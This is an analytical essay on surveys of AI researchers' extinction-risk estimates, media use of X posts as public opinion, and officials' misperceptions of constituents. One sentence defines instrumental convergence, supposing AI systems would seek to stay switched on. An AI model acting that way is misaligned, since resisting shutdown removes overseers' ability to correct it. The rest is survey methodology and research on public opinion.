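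### The 3% figure

A question about people's greatest worry can't show how many take a danger seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. (American voters' answers about AI showed the same pattern.)

No single worry attracted many researchers. Existential risk drew a share similar to those for inequality (3.8%) and privacy (4.0%), and such low shares don't show that researchers don't care about these issues.

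The coders also put some closely related worries into separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, but the true total is somewhat lower because one answer could count in up to three categories, and some of the alignment answers concerned present-day systems. Merging other related categories would also produce bigger groups. O'Donovan and colleagues report that almost 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk was clearly not the main worry of this sample, but 3% is the lowest figure anyone could reasonably quote for it.

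The claim about public representations has weaker support, because O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public and did not measure the content of media or online posts. The short videos on TikTok and YouTube don't fit their account very well, since existential risk drew roughly 2% of views there, less than its share of researchers' answers. The claim is more plausible for X in September 2026, or for policy debates. "Normal" is also an odd label for a group in which 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, although the survey left AGI undefined.

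### Asking for a probability

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, produced much more alarming headlines. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

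In this survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The 87% in the later survey and the 5% in this one are therefore easy to reconcile, since the same person could give both answers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate study by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists, compared with 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits.

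Respondents also received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the answers varied with the wording.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
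| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the third row should not be higher than the median in the second, yet it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that respondents were giving rough impressions rather than calculated probabilities.

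Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are almost the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk were almost a million times lower among those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike.

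Journalists tend to leave out details of these surveys. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median as a shared forecast. Half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or less, many gave far more, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

Researchers can make the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel of experts to predict what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first published this as the probability of the scenario and corrected it after a critic objected. The predicted share and the probability can be very different. If every panellist were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one, the average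 would be 23% even though nobody expected most panellists to choose "rapid".

### Who answered

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that worried researchers were more likely to take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that 85% of the people invited didn't answer, and suspected that many of them were unconcerned about AI.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that respondents received about $50, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These respondents seem unlikely to have taken part out of a passion for the subject.

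The formula for heavy posters on X also shows how much bias it would take to change the picture. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were *r* times as likely to respond as their colleagues. They made up 47% of the people who answered the second question in the table, so their true share *p* satisfies

*0.47 = pr / (pr + 1 − p)*

If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 31%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 23%. A strong response bias would therefore mean that the true share is a large minority rather than a near-majority.

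Surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than others to answer the AI Impacts survey, and those who did answer gave higher risk estimates.

O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, had a response rate less than a third of the AI Impacts survey's, and report no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. They concede that some self-selection is likely. They also object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. The second objection is fair when the numbers are used as forecasts, but the AI Impacts survey is still the stronger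 record of what researchers were willing to say about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues' London survey gives a better idea of what else researchers worry about.

### Who counts as an expert

Answers to the same survey question depend on who counts as an expert. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The choice of panel could therefore change the result more than tenfold. However, the study included only 15 existential-risk specialists, and people who think extinction is likely have more reason to enter that profession.

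An audience can be even less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their median was in the 40–60% band, around ten times the researchers' 5%. The surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend an event on AI risk.

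For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve attention and still be overstated.

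The groups in Field's sample differed widely on whether the risks are overstated. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that they are, academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The sample included only ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in which Field also took part.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI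 have more reason to read about it.

Experts' views may depend as much on where they work as on what they have read. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI's abilities than staff at the leading companies were. That fits Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are more worried than outsiders realise, though 25 interviews can't show how common the worry is.

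Panels chosen for their policy knowledge have other priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies' influence over regulators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. Participants in such studies typically answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. Agreement in the last round is partly a product of this method, so it doesn't represent 272 independent opinions.

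### Experts and the public

Several comparisons have found that experts worry less about AI than the public does. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described surveys of about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 US adults. Job losses greatly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts, while 13% of the public and 51% of the experts would trust AI with important decisions.

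The German researcher Philipp Brauner and colleagues found a similar pattern in early 2023. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that 119 academic experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,110 members of the German public rated a selection of 71 scenarios. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgements about three times as strongly as expected risks, and the experts thought apocalyptic outcomes highly unlikely. The public was much more sensitive to risk.

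People who build AI worry less about its dangers than the public does, though a reader who knew only the September 2026 warnings would probably expect the opposite. Their lower level of worry does not prove that the public is wrong, since they may underrate the dangers because they like the work or depend on it.

Pew also asked the experts how often people in the United States interact with AI. Nearly 80% said several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults reported doing so. Part of the difference may arise because people don't always notice AI in the products they use. Still, experts who overestimate how often the public uses AI may also misjudge public attitudes toward it.

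### Open statements as evidence

Advocates often support claims about expert opinion with lists of signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims there is a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. As evidence, it cites a 2023 statement with hundreds of prominent signatories, warnings from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several company leaders, and an AI Impacts survey in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

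The 38% is a poor choice, since 62% gave a lower figure. The same survey contains better support, as 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. After reading the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called it a very important problem or one of the field's most important, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

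Signatures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many people declined to sign. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its newsletter counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. A thousand signatures would mean 50% support if the organisers had asked 2,000 people, but 1% if 100,000 had seen the statement and considered signing. The data also don't distinguish people who refused on principle from those who never opened the email. One thousand names equal about 0.6% of the 165,226 authors that O'Donovan and colleagues identified, and many signatories were not AI researchers.

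People also sign the same statement for different reasons. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes signatories ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. One person might sign because they fear such systems and another because the warnings annoy them, so even a complete count of signatures would not measure alarm about AI.

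A good reply to this criticism is that the organisers of such statements may only want to show that a view is respectable. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its web page, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement aims to overcome this. A few eminent names are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist is worried. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule may also learn from the list of signatories that others feel the same, which could reduce pluralistic ignorance.

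Readers risk overcorrecting. Organisers put the most famous signatories first, and famous people have large audiences, so a list that shows a minority exists can also make it look like a majority.

### Exaggerated or hidden alarm

Readers who take posts like Coxon's to represent the whole field probably overestimate how alarmed AI researchers are. In 2023 the typical researcher expected good outcomes and put the risk of something like extinction at about 5%, with no time limit. Putting it above 10% within ten years is far more extreme, especially since the typical researcher at the time didn't expect machines to match humans at every task until the 2040s.

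But the posts can't have invented the concern. In 2023, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the claim that only a few eccentrics worry about extinction is further from the truth than a summary of Coxon's thread. Similarly, 36% of language researchers in 2022 found an AI catastrophe plausible. Researchers may also help hide this concern themselves. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers who think most public fear is confused may hesitate to add to it, even if they privately give catastrophe a 5% chance.

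Both accounts describe what readers supposedly believe about researchers, but none of these surveys measured those beliefs. The misperception gap could be positive among people who follow AI safety accounts and negative among people who follow their critics.

Researchers' views have probably moved too. The main figures date from 2023 and 2024, and experts have tended to underestimate progress since. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert did not expect the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results of the project's 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

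*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Part of this large apparent shift may come from the wording of the 2023 question, which asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. A person can favour a slowdown as a precaution without feeling optimistic about it.

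## Journalists who treat posts as public opinion

Most Americans don't use X, so posts there can shape the wider public's idea of what people think about AI only if they spread beyond the platform, most likely through the news. Reporters read X, quote posts from it and sometimes present them as the public's reaction.

### Coverage of the 2016 election

The fullest evidence on this comes from the 2016 US presidential election. *Social Media as Public Opinion* (McGregor, 2019) examines how journalists used social media to show what voters thought. The dissertation behind it, *Social (Media) Construction of Public Opinion by Elites* (McGregor, 2018), describes the method. McGregor searched the election coverage of 111 news outlets and found 2,299 stories that mentioned social media. She discarded those that didn't use posts to represent the public, such as articles about Donald Trump's own tweets,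 and analysed a random half of the remaining 770.

| What the story did | Share of 385 stories |
|---|---|
| Quoted individual posts | 57% |
| Reported counts, such as likes or mentions | 54% |
| Used posts or counts to show how a candidate or party was doing | 75% |
| Used them to describe opinion on an issue | 26% |
| Gave any detail of how the reporter got the material | 50% |

The standard for the last row was low. McGregor had planned to look for the details that pollsters are supposed to publish, such as the number of people surveyed and the dates, but so few stories gave them that mentioning that a hashtag was trending was enough. About 70% of the stories with counts met this standard, compared with 36% of those that quoted individual posts. Readers of stories that quoted tweets usually had no way of knowing why the reporter had picked them.

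These percentages describe stories that McGregor selected because they used social media in this way, so they don't show how common the practice was. The 770 stories average about seven per outlet over 19 months, although the keyword search probably missed many others.

### What reporters said they trusted

McGregor also interviewed 18 of the journalists who wrote the stories, and they disagreed about what they could learn from social media. Philip Bump of *The Washington Post* called using it to gauge opinion "intellectually offensive", because its users don't represent the population. James Hohmann, at the same paper, used it to declare the winner of a debate by the next morning and could support his verdict with "30 really good tweets".

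A reporter can easily find thirty tweets praising a candidate. If a debate draws 5,000 posts and 1% of them praise that candidate, the reporter has 50 to choose from.

Most of the journalists said they read many posts and chose ones that seemed typical. Some quoted only verified accounts, and David Mack of BuzzFeed might choose the post with the most likes or the clearest wording. Many found posts in their own feeds, which they admitted were mostly other journalists and political insiders. Others relied on Dataminr, a service that alerts newsrooms to tweets attracting attention. Jason Silverstein of the New York *Daily News* compared it to an assignment editor. None of the stories McGregor analysed disclosed its use. When competing newsrooms get the same alerts, several articles about an online backlash may all be based on the same few tweets.

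Andrew Kahn of Slate thought reporters liked the numbers because they seem objective. Facebook, Twitter and Google sent reporters statistics during debates, and campaign staff told McGregor that they promoted favourable figures to influence who commentators thought had won. Some reporters were uneasy about depending on data that only the companies could check.

Many of the journalists worried that Twitter misled their colleagues, but few thought they were misled themselves. McGregor calls this a third-journalist effect, after the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media messages influence other people more than oneself.

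### Experiments with journalists

In *Twitter's Influence on News Judgment* (2020), McGregor and Logan Molyneux tested whether the source of an item changes how newsworthy journalists think it is. They showed 212 working US journalists items that looked like either tweets or headlines from the Associated Press news agency. Journalists who rarely used Twitter for work rated the tweets less newsworthy than the headlines. Those who used it routinely, and those with less experience, rated the two equally newsworthy.

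The first group might miss real news because it appeared on Twitter, and the second might give an unchecked post the same weight as an edited report. McGregor and Molyneux randomly assigned the format but not the journalists' Twitter habits, so the experiment can't show that using Twitter changed anyone's judgement. A reporter can also consider a tweet newsworthy without believing that the public agrees with it.

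*From the Streets to the Tweets* (Beckers and Strikovic, 2026) addresses that question more directly. The experiment gave 143 political journalists in Flanders, Belgium, different kinds of evidence about public opinion. The journalists rated polls as more representative than Twitter, but a selection of citizens' tweets had the strongest influence on their own estimates of public opinion, especially on lighter news topics. Knowing that a source is poor evidently doesn't stop it from influencing journalists, so the confidence of the American reporters in 2016 looks misplaced.

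The direction of the resulting error may depend on the platform and the country. *Shifting Sources, Shifting Views* (2026) compares surveys of Flemish political journalists from 2018 and 2022. Journalists relied more on social platforms to gauge opinion in 2022, and the more weight they gave to these platforms, the more right-wing they believed their audiences were. This correlation could also arise if journalists who already thought their audience was right-wing paid more attention to angry comments online.

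### After many journalists left X

American journalists use X less than they used to. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 69% named Twitter as one of the two social media sites they used most for work. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations firms, has more recent figures. According to Borges, in *Examining Muck Rack's "State of Journalism in 2026" Report*, 17% of journalists now consider X the most valuable platform, down from 36% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who call social media very important for producing their work fell from 33% to 21%. The 2026 sample was 897 journalists, most of them in the US, according to MediaPost's *Journalists Sound Off*.

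Many journalists still use X, however. Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 markets. Of these, 37% listed X among the platforms they used most for work, compared with 62% for LinkedIn, and 45% relied on social media for story ideas. Cision also serves the PR industry and surveyed people in its own databases, so neither survey is a random sample.

McGregor's results therefore probably overstate how much a typical political reporter depends on X today. Reporters who cover AI may be an exception, because so many researchers and company staff still argue on X.

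### From a post to an official

A post becomes "public feeling" in several steps, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others.

When a post draws engagement, X's ranking shows it to more people, and its likes and shares become visible signs of support. Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) argue that people treat such counts as cues to public opinion, although the counts reflect real opinion even less reliably than street interviews do.

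A reporter may describe a post as a public reaction, perhaps writing that people are furious about a new AI product. Journalists made such claims long before Twitter existed, and social media gave them posts to quote as support. *The People Are Angry* (Beckers, 2024) cites a study of television news in the autumn of 2001, in which claims without supporting evidence made up more than half of all references to public opinion in both the US and the UK. Beckers' own analysis of 3,894 Flemish news items from 2018 and 2019 found at least one such unsupported claim in 12.7% of them.

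Readers then share the article, and many accept the quoted posts as evidence of what people think. Ross and Dumitrescu tested this in *'Vox Twitterati'* by adding tweets to a balanced online news article, and found that the tweets changed readers' impressions of public opinion.

The last step, in which officials take the coverage as a sign of what voters want, has the least direct evidence. Officials who use X can also see the posts directly. Either way, they usually do not learn how many people wrote the original posts.

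Reporters covering AI seem to favour industry voices as well as those of ordinary users. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of articles about AI in six British news outlets and found that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This content analysis predates ChatGPT by four years, so the balance may have changed.

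### Two articles about the public mood on AI

In April 2026, TechCrunch reported on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data about AI. The report's chapter on public opinion draws on surveys conducted in more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026. TechCrunch wrote that experts and the public increasingly disagreed about AI, and cited both poll results and posts from X as evidence of the public mood.

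The polls provide good evidence of a gap between the public and experts, since Pew found the public far more worried about job losses. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because showing that would take at least two comparable surveys of both groups. Even public concern has barely moved since 2023 on Pew's main measure, although Quinnipiac found growing pessimism.

The posts show that some people hold a view strongly enough to publish it, and what reasons they give. A reporter could accurately use them to explain why some people dislike AI. But the posts can't show how many people agree, and quoting more of them wouldn't help, because the reporter would still be choosing from what X displayed.

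Slashdot's *Stanford Report Highlights Growing Disconnect Between AI Insiders and Everyone Else* reprinted extracts from the article, keeping the poll figures but leaving out the posts from X, which were the weaker evidence. Someone who shared only the most striking post would have left out the poll figures instead.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* relied on X much more heavily. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could end humanity, Axios wrote that the past 36 hours showed "how fast politics and public opinion are moving". Its evidence was 142 million views on X and politicians' responses, and it cited no poll.

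A view count can't support the claim about public opinion. If 18% of about 270 million American adults use X, that is roughly 49 million people, and 142 million views would be about three per American user. The total must therefore include repeat views, views from abroad, or both, and it also includes views from people who thought Coxon was wrong.

The claim about politics has better support. Axios named five members of Congress who had responded. One was Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening". But two of the five, Ted Lieu and Bernie Sanders, had already proposed restrictions on AI, so their statements are not evidence that the post changed their minds.

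Axios also wrote that public opinion had turned quickly against data centres. It gave no figures either, but the Annenberg surveys support the claim. A reporter who judges public opinion by what is prominent online will sometimes be right, and readers can't tell when without a poll.

### The case for quoting posts

The best argument for the practice is that polls cover only the questions pollsters think to ask. McGregor quotes the political scientist John Zaller, who thought that most of the opinions polls record exist only "in the presence of a pollster". People who have never thought about AI regulation will still pick an answer when asked, while a person who writes an angry post about it unprompted at least has an opinion.

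Posts can also reveal arguments and organised groups. In 2016 reporters used hashtags to cover the Black Lives Matter movement and the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Paul Singer of *USA Today* told McGregor that social media was more useful for learning what motivated people than which candidate they preferred. The artists who coordinate requests to remove AI content from TikTok are a similar case. A poll could measure how many people agree with them but wouldn't show that they had organised, which a legislator would want to know.

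Some journalists also thought social media had shown an enthusiasm for Trump in 2016 that the polls missed. They may have been right about the enthusiasm, but Hillary Clinton won the popular vote, as national polls had indicated. Posts can show how strongly people feel but give little indication of how many people feel that way.

The risk grows when someone has an interest in faking public sentiment. McGregor (2019), in *Watching the Democratic debate tonight*, warns that reporters who quote posts as public opinion may bring bots, trolls and foreign influence campaigns into the news. Paid posts about AI policy could get into the news the same way if even one reporter mistook them for a public reaction.

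The defence is also most convincing for stories about issues, where posts can add reasons that a poll leaves out, but only 26% of the stories McGregor found used social media to cover issues. Three-quarters used it to show which candidate was doing well, which pollsters were already measuring and were better equipped to measure.

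## Congressional staff and their constituents' opinions

A post that reporters present as public opinion can affect AI policy only if officials believe it. In the US Congress, staff do much of the judging of what voters want. They also sort the mail, meet lobbyists and advise members on how to vote. Senior staff are often badly wrong about their constituents' opinions, but the main survey to find this took place in 2016, included no questions about AI and didn't test whether social media caused the errors.

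### The 2016 survey

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey emailed in August 2016 to the top policy staff in every House and Senate office, usually the chief of staff and the legislative director. The survey received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6% (some offices forbid staff to answer surveys). The respondents resembled senior staff in general on most measures, but 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staff.

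The aides surveyed used a 0–100% slider to estimate what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies. Congress had recently considered proposals on all five, so the aides had good reason to know what constituents thought.

Few pollsters survey individual districts, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated local opinion using multilevel regression and post-stratification. This method uses a large national survey to work out how opinion varies with people's characteristics and where they live, then applies the results to each district's population. Most of the data came from a 2016 online survey of about 50,000 adults, and the figures on carbon limits came from earlier work. The carbon estimates were within about seven points of local polls when researchers compared them, and 72% of the aides' guesses were off by more than that.

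| Policy | Real support across constituencies | What staff guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low, as did Democratic staff on average, by less |
| More infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low, as did Democratic staff on average, by less |
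| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low and nearly every Republican aide too high |

Aides were also poor at judging how their own constituency differed from others. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues looked at each party's staff separately on each policy, and aides' guesses rose significantly with actual local support in only two of the ten comparisons.

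Thinking only of the people who vote for their member doesn't seem to explain the aides' errors. Every aide in the 18 follow-up interviews had taken the question to mean all residents. On carbon limits, the guesses didn't track the views of the member's own party supporters either. Nationally, people who said they would definitely vote held almost the same opinions as everyone else.

### A conservative bias or cautious guessing?

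Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that staff tend to overestimate how conservative their constituents are, because staff underestimated support for every policy except repeal of the health law. But the four underestimated policies had majority support almost everywhere, so an aide who had no idea and guessed near 50% would also have underestimated support. Staff erred in both directions on repeal, where support was closer to 50%.

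Adding a conservative policy that most constituents supported would have helped separate the two explanations. If aides had underestimated support for that policy too, caution would look like the better explanation. Caution can't explain everything, however, because guesses ranged from 0% to 100%, and caution wouldn't make Democratic and Republican aides err in opposite directions on health care.

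### Who made the larger errors

Aides with more years in Congress were no more accurate than newcomers. Aides whose members faced close elections generally did no better. The main exception was gun policy, where Republican aides from competitive seats made smaller errors than those from safe ones. Even so, a Republican aide who expected their member to win by two points would typically have underestimated support for background checks by about 43 points.

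Aides' own opinions mattered more. On each policy, aides who supported it gave higher estimates of constituents' support, relative to actual support, than aides who opposed it. The difference ranged from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 points on gun background checks. This is the false consensus effect that Ross and colleagues found among Stanford students.

Aides also made smaller errors when they relied more on liberal and mass-membership groups, such as the Sierra Club and the labour federation AFL-CIO, than on conservative and business groups, such as the National Rifle Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. Errors were larger when a member got a greater share of campaign money from industries the policy affected, and smaller in places with more union members.

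These correlations don't show that lobbying misled anyone, because a conservative aide may both prefer to talk to conservative groups and assume that constituents share conservative views. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones, because the two usually took the same side. Liberal groups agreed with most of the public on gun background checks, carbon limits and the minimum wage. But on an issue where most constituents sided with business, relying on liberal groups might make an aide less accurate.

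### Donors and letters

The survey included two experiments to help identify a cause. The first was a list experiment, which lets people admit something embarrassing without revealing who has admitted it. Aides saw a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, such as a business or union representative, and said only how many had done so. Half the aides saw four items, and the other half saw the same four plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member".

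Aides who saw the short list agreed with 2.84 items on average, and those who saw the long list agreed with 3.30. The difference implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a donor group. This estimate is very imprecise because each half had only about 50 aides. The standard error is 27 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8% to 98%.

Aides also weren't asked whether the money mattered. An aide who learned something useful from a group that had donated would have given the same answer as one who wanted to keep the donor happy. The question didn't mention constituents either, so the result can't show that donors distort aides' guesses about public opinion.

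The second experiment tested that link more directly. The researchers asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied the details. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of their constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when the writers described themselves simply as constituents and 29% when they were members of a non-profit citizens' group.

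That result is strange because employees of one company share an interest in its success, so they should be a worse guide to a whole district than people with less in common. The comparison involved only 17 to 36 aides per group, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between employees and the citizens' group was still larger than chance would be likely to produce (p < 0.01).

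Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that letters seemed more representative when there were more of them. On a four-point scale, two letters scored 1.92, twenty scored 2.38 and two hundred scored 2.59, though the difference between twenty and two hundred could easily be chance. A House district has roughly 760,000 residents, so even 200 letters come from about one resident in 3,800, and those residents are self-selected.

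Aides were less likely to tell their member about letters that closely resembled one another, and gave those letters less weight in their advice. Similar wording can reveal that an advocacy group organised the letters. Now that a chatbot can write 200 different letters in minutes, staff may find such campaigns harder to recognise.

### What social media had to do with it

According to the interviews, offices log calls, emails and letters in databases, then count how many people are for and against a bill. They rarely poll constituents on policy, partly because of the cost. On the many issues that produce little mail, staff ask interest groups and other organised constituents for their views, which Henderson and colleagues call "provoked petitioning". Staff also said they paid little attention to form emails from online campaigns.

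Social media came up in the interviews only as one of several extra methods some offices use, along with town halls and meetings with constituents. The survey didn't measure how much time aides spent on social media or which posts they saw, so it can't show whether social media contributed to the errors.

Officials misjudged the public long before social media existed. *Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, cites a 1965 study by Sigel and Friesema that reached pessimistic conclusions about how well American community leaders understood public opinion.

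### Politicians in other places

Elected politicians make similar mistakes. In 2018 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that state politicians in both US parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Conservatives are more likely to contact their representatives, which may explain part of the error. Most candidates for state office didn't conduct polls, so they had little evidence to correct the impression these contacts gave them.

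Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found in 2023 that politicians in other Western democracies also overestimated how right-wing voters were. In a broader test of accuracy by Walgrave, Pilet and colleagues, 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland made more than 10,000 estimates of voters' opinions between 2018 and 2019. The politicians did better than random guessing but hardly better than ordinary citizens. They often misjudged which side the majority was on, and were no more accurate about their own party's voters than about the general public.

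In a newer study, the researcher Tanase asked 100 British MPs in early 2025 to estimate public support for green policies, and also surveyed more than 600 Flemish politicians, according to EIC. The MPs significantly overestimated public resistance, according to a University of Cambridge account republished by TherapyToronto.

Citizens can also perceive public opinion as more conservative than it is. Fornaro (2025), in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, surveyed 1,536 US adults in February 2023, seven months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Respondents underestimated support for abortion access in most circumstances, and people who called themselves "pro-life" accounted for most of the error. However, the largest error was only about 0.19 points on a scale from −3 to 3, or 3% of its range.

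### Unelected insiders

Alexander Furnas and Tim LaPira studied people who influence policy without holding federal elected office, including lobbyists, civil servants, judges' clerks and political journalists. They asked these insiders and a sample of likely voters about ten policies. Furnas described the results in the Niskanen Center podcast interview *Elites misperceive the public* (2024). Insiders overestimated public support by about 12 points for policies they strongly favoured and underestimated it by about 12 points for policies they strongly opposed.

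The insiders did not generally overestimate how conservative the public was. Republican insiders thought the public was slightly more conservative than it was, and Democratic insiders thought it was slightly more liberal. The size of the errors didn't depend on people's professions, how strongly they identified with a party, or how much more they trusted sources from their own side. The last result is slight evidence against the theory that partisan media caused the errors, but Furnas and LaPira measured which sources people trusted, not which ones they read.

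Furnas suspects that elected officials and their staff misjudge the public differently because they hear from it directly. The people who write letters and attend town halls tend to be older, whiter and better off, and so more conservative. The choice of policies could also have affected the result, since about eight of the ten were associated with Democrats.

In *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) reran the original study's code, then substituted public opinion data from a separate, nationally representative survey taken at the same time. The main findings held up, with errors of about ten points in each direction.

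### When officials project and when they stereotype

Foreign policy leaders make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much the public agrees with them. Political scientists working with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a US research organisation, found this by analysing seven pairs of surveys conducted between 2004 and 2024. The surveys covered 13,687 members of the public and 4,852 leaders from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups.

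The leaders estimated public opinion on 24 questions and came close to the real figure on only one. On average, 80% of them underestimated support for international engagement, such as trade and military aid, and 93% overestimated support for isolationist policies, such as a smaller commitment to NATO. Their estimates had almost no correlation with actual support (0.06). In four studies of domestic issues, including the survey of congressional staff, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

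In a 2018 experiment, leaders and members of the public read about a hypothetical invasion in Africa and said whether the United States should send its military to stop it. Researchers told half of them that NATO supported the intervention and the other half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised public approval by 19 points, but the leaders' estimates of public approval rose by only 4 points.

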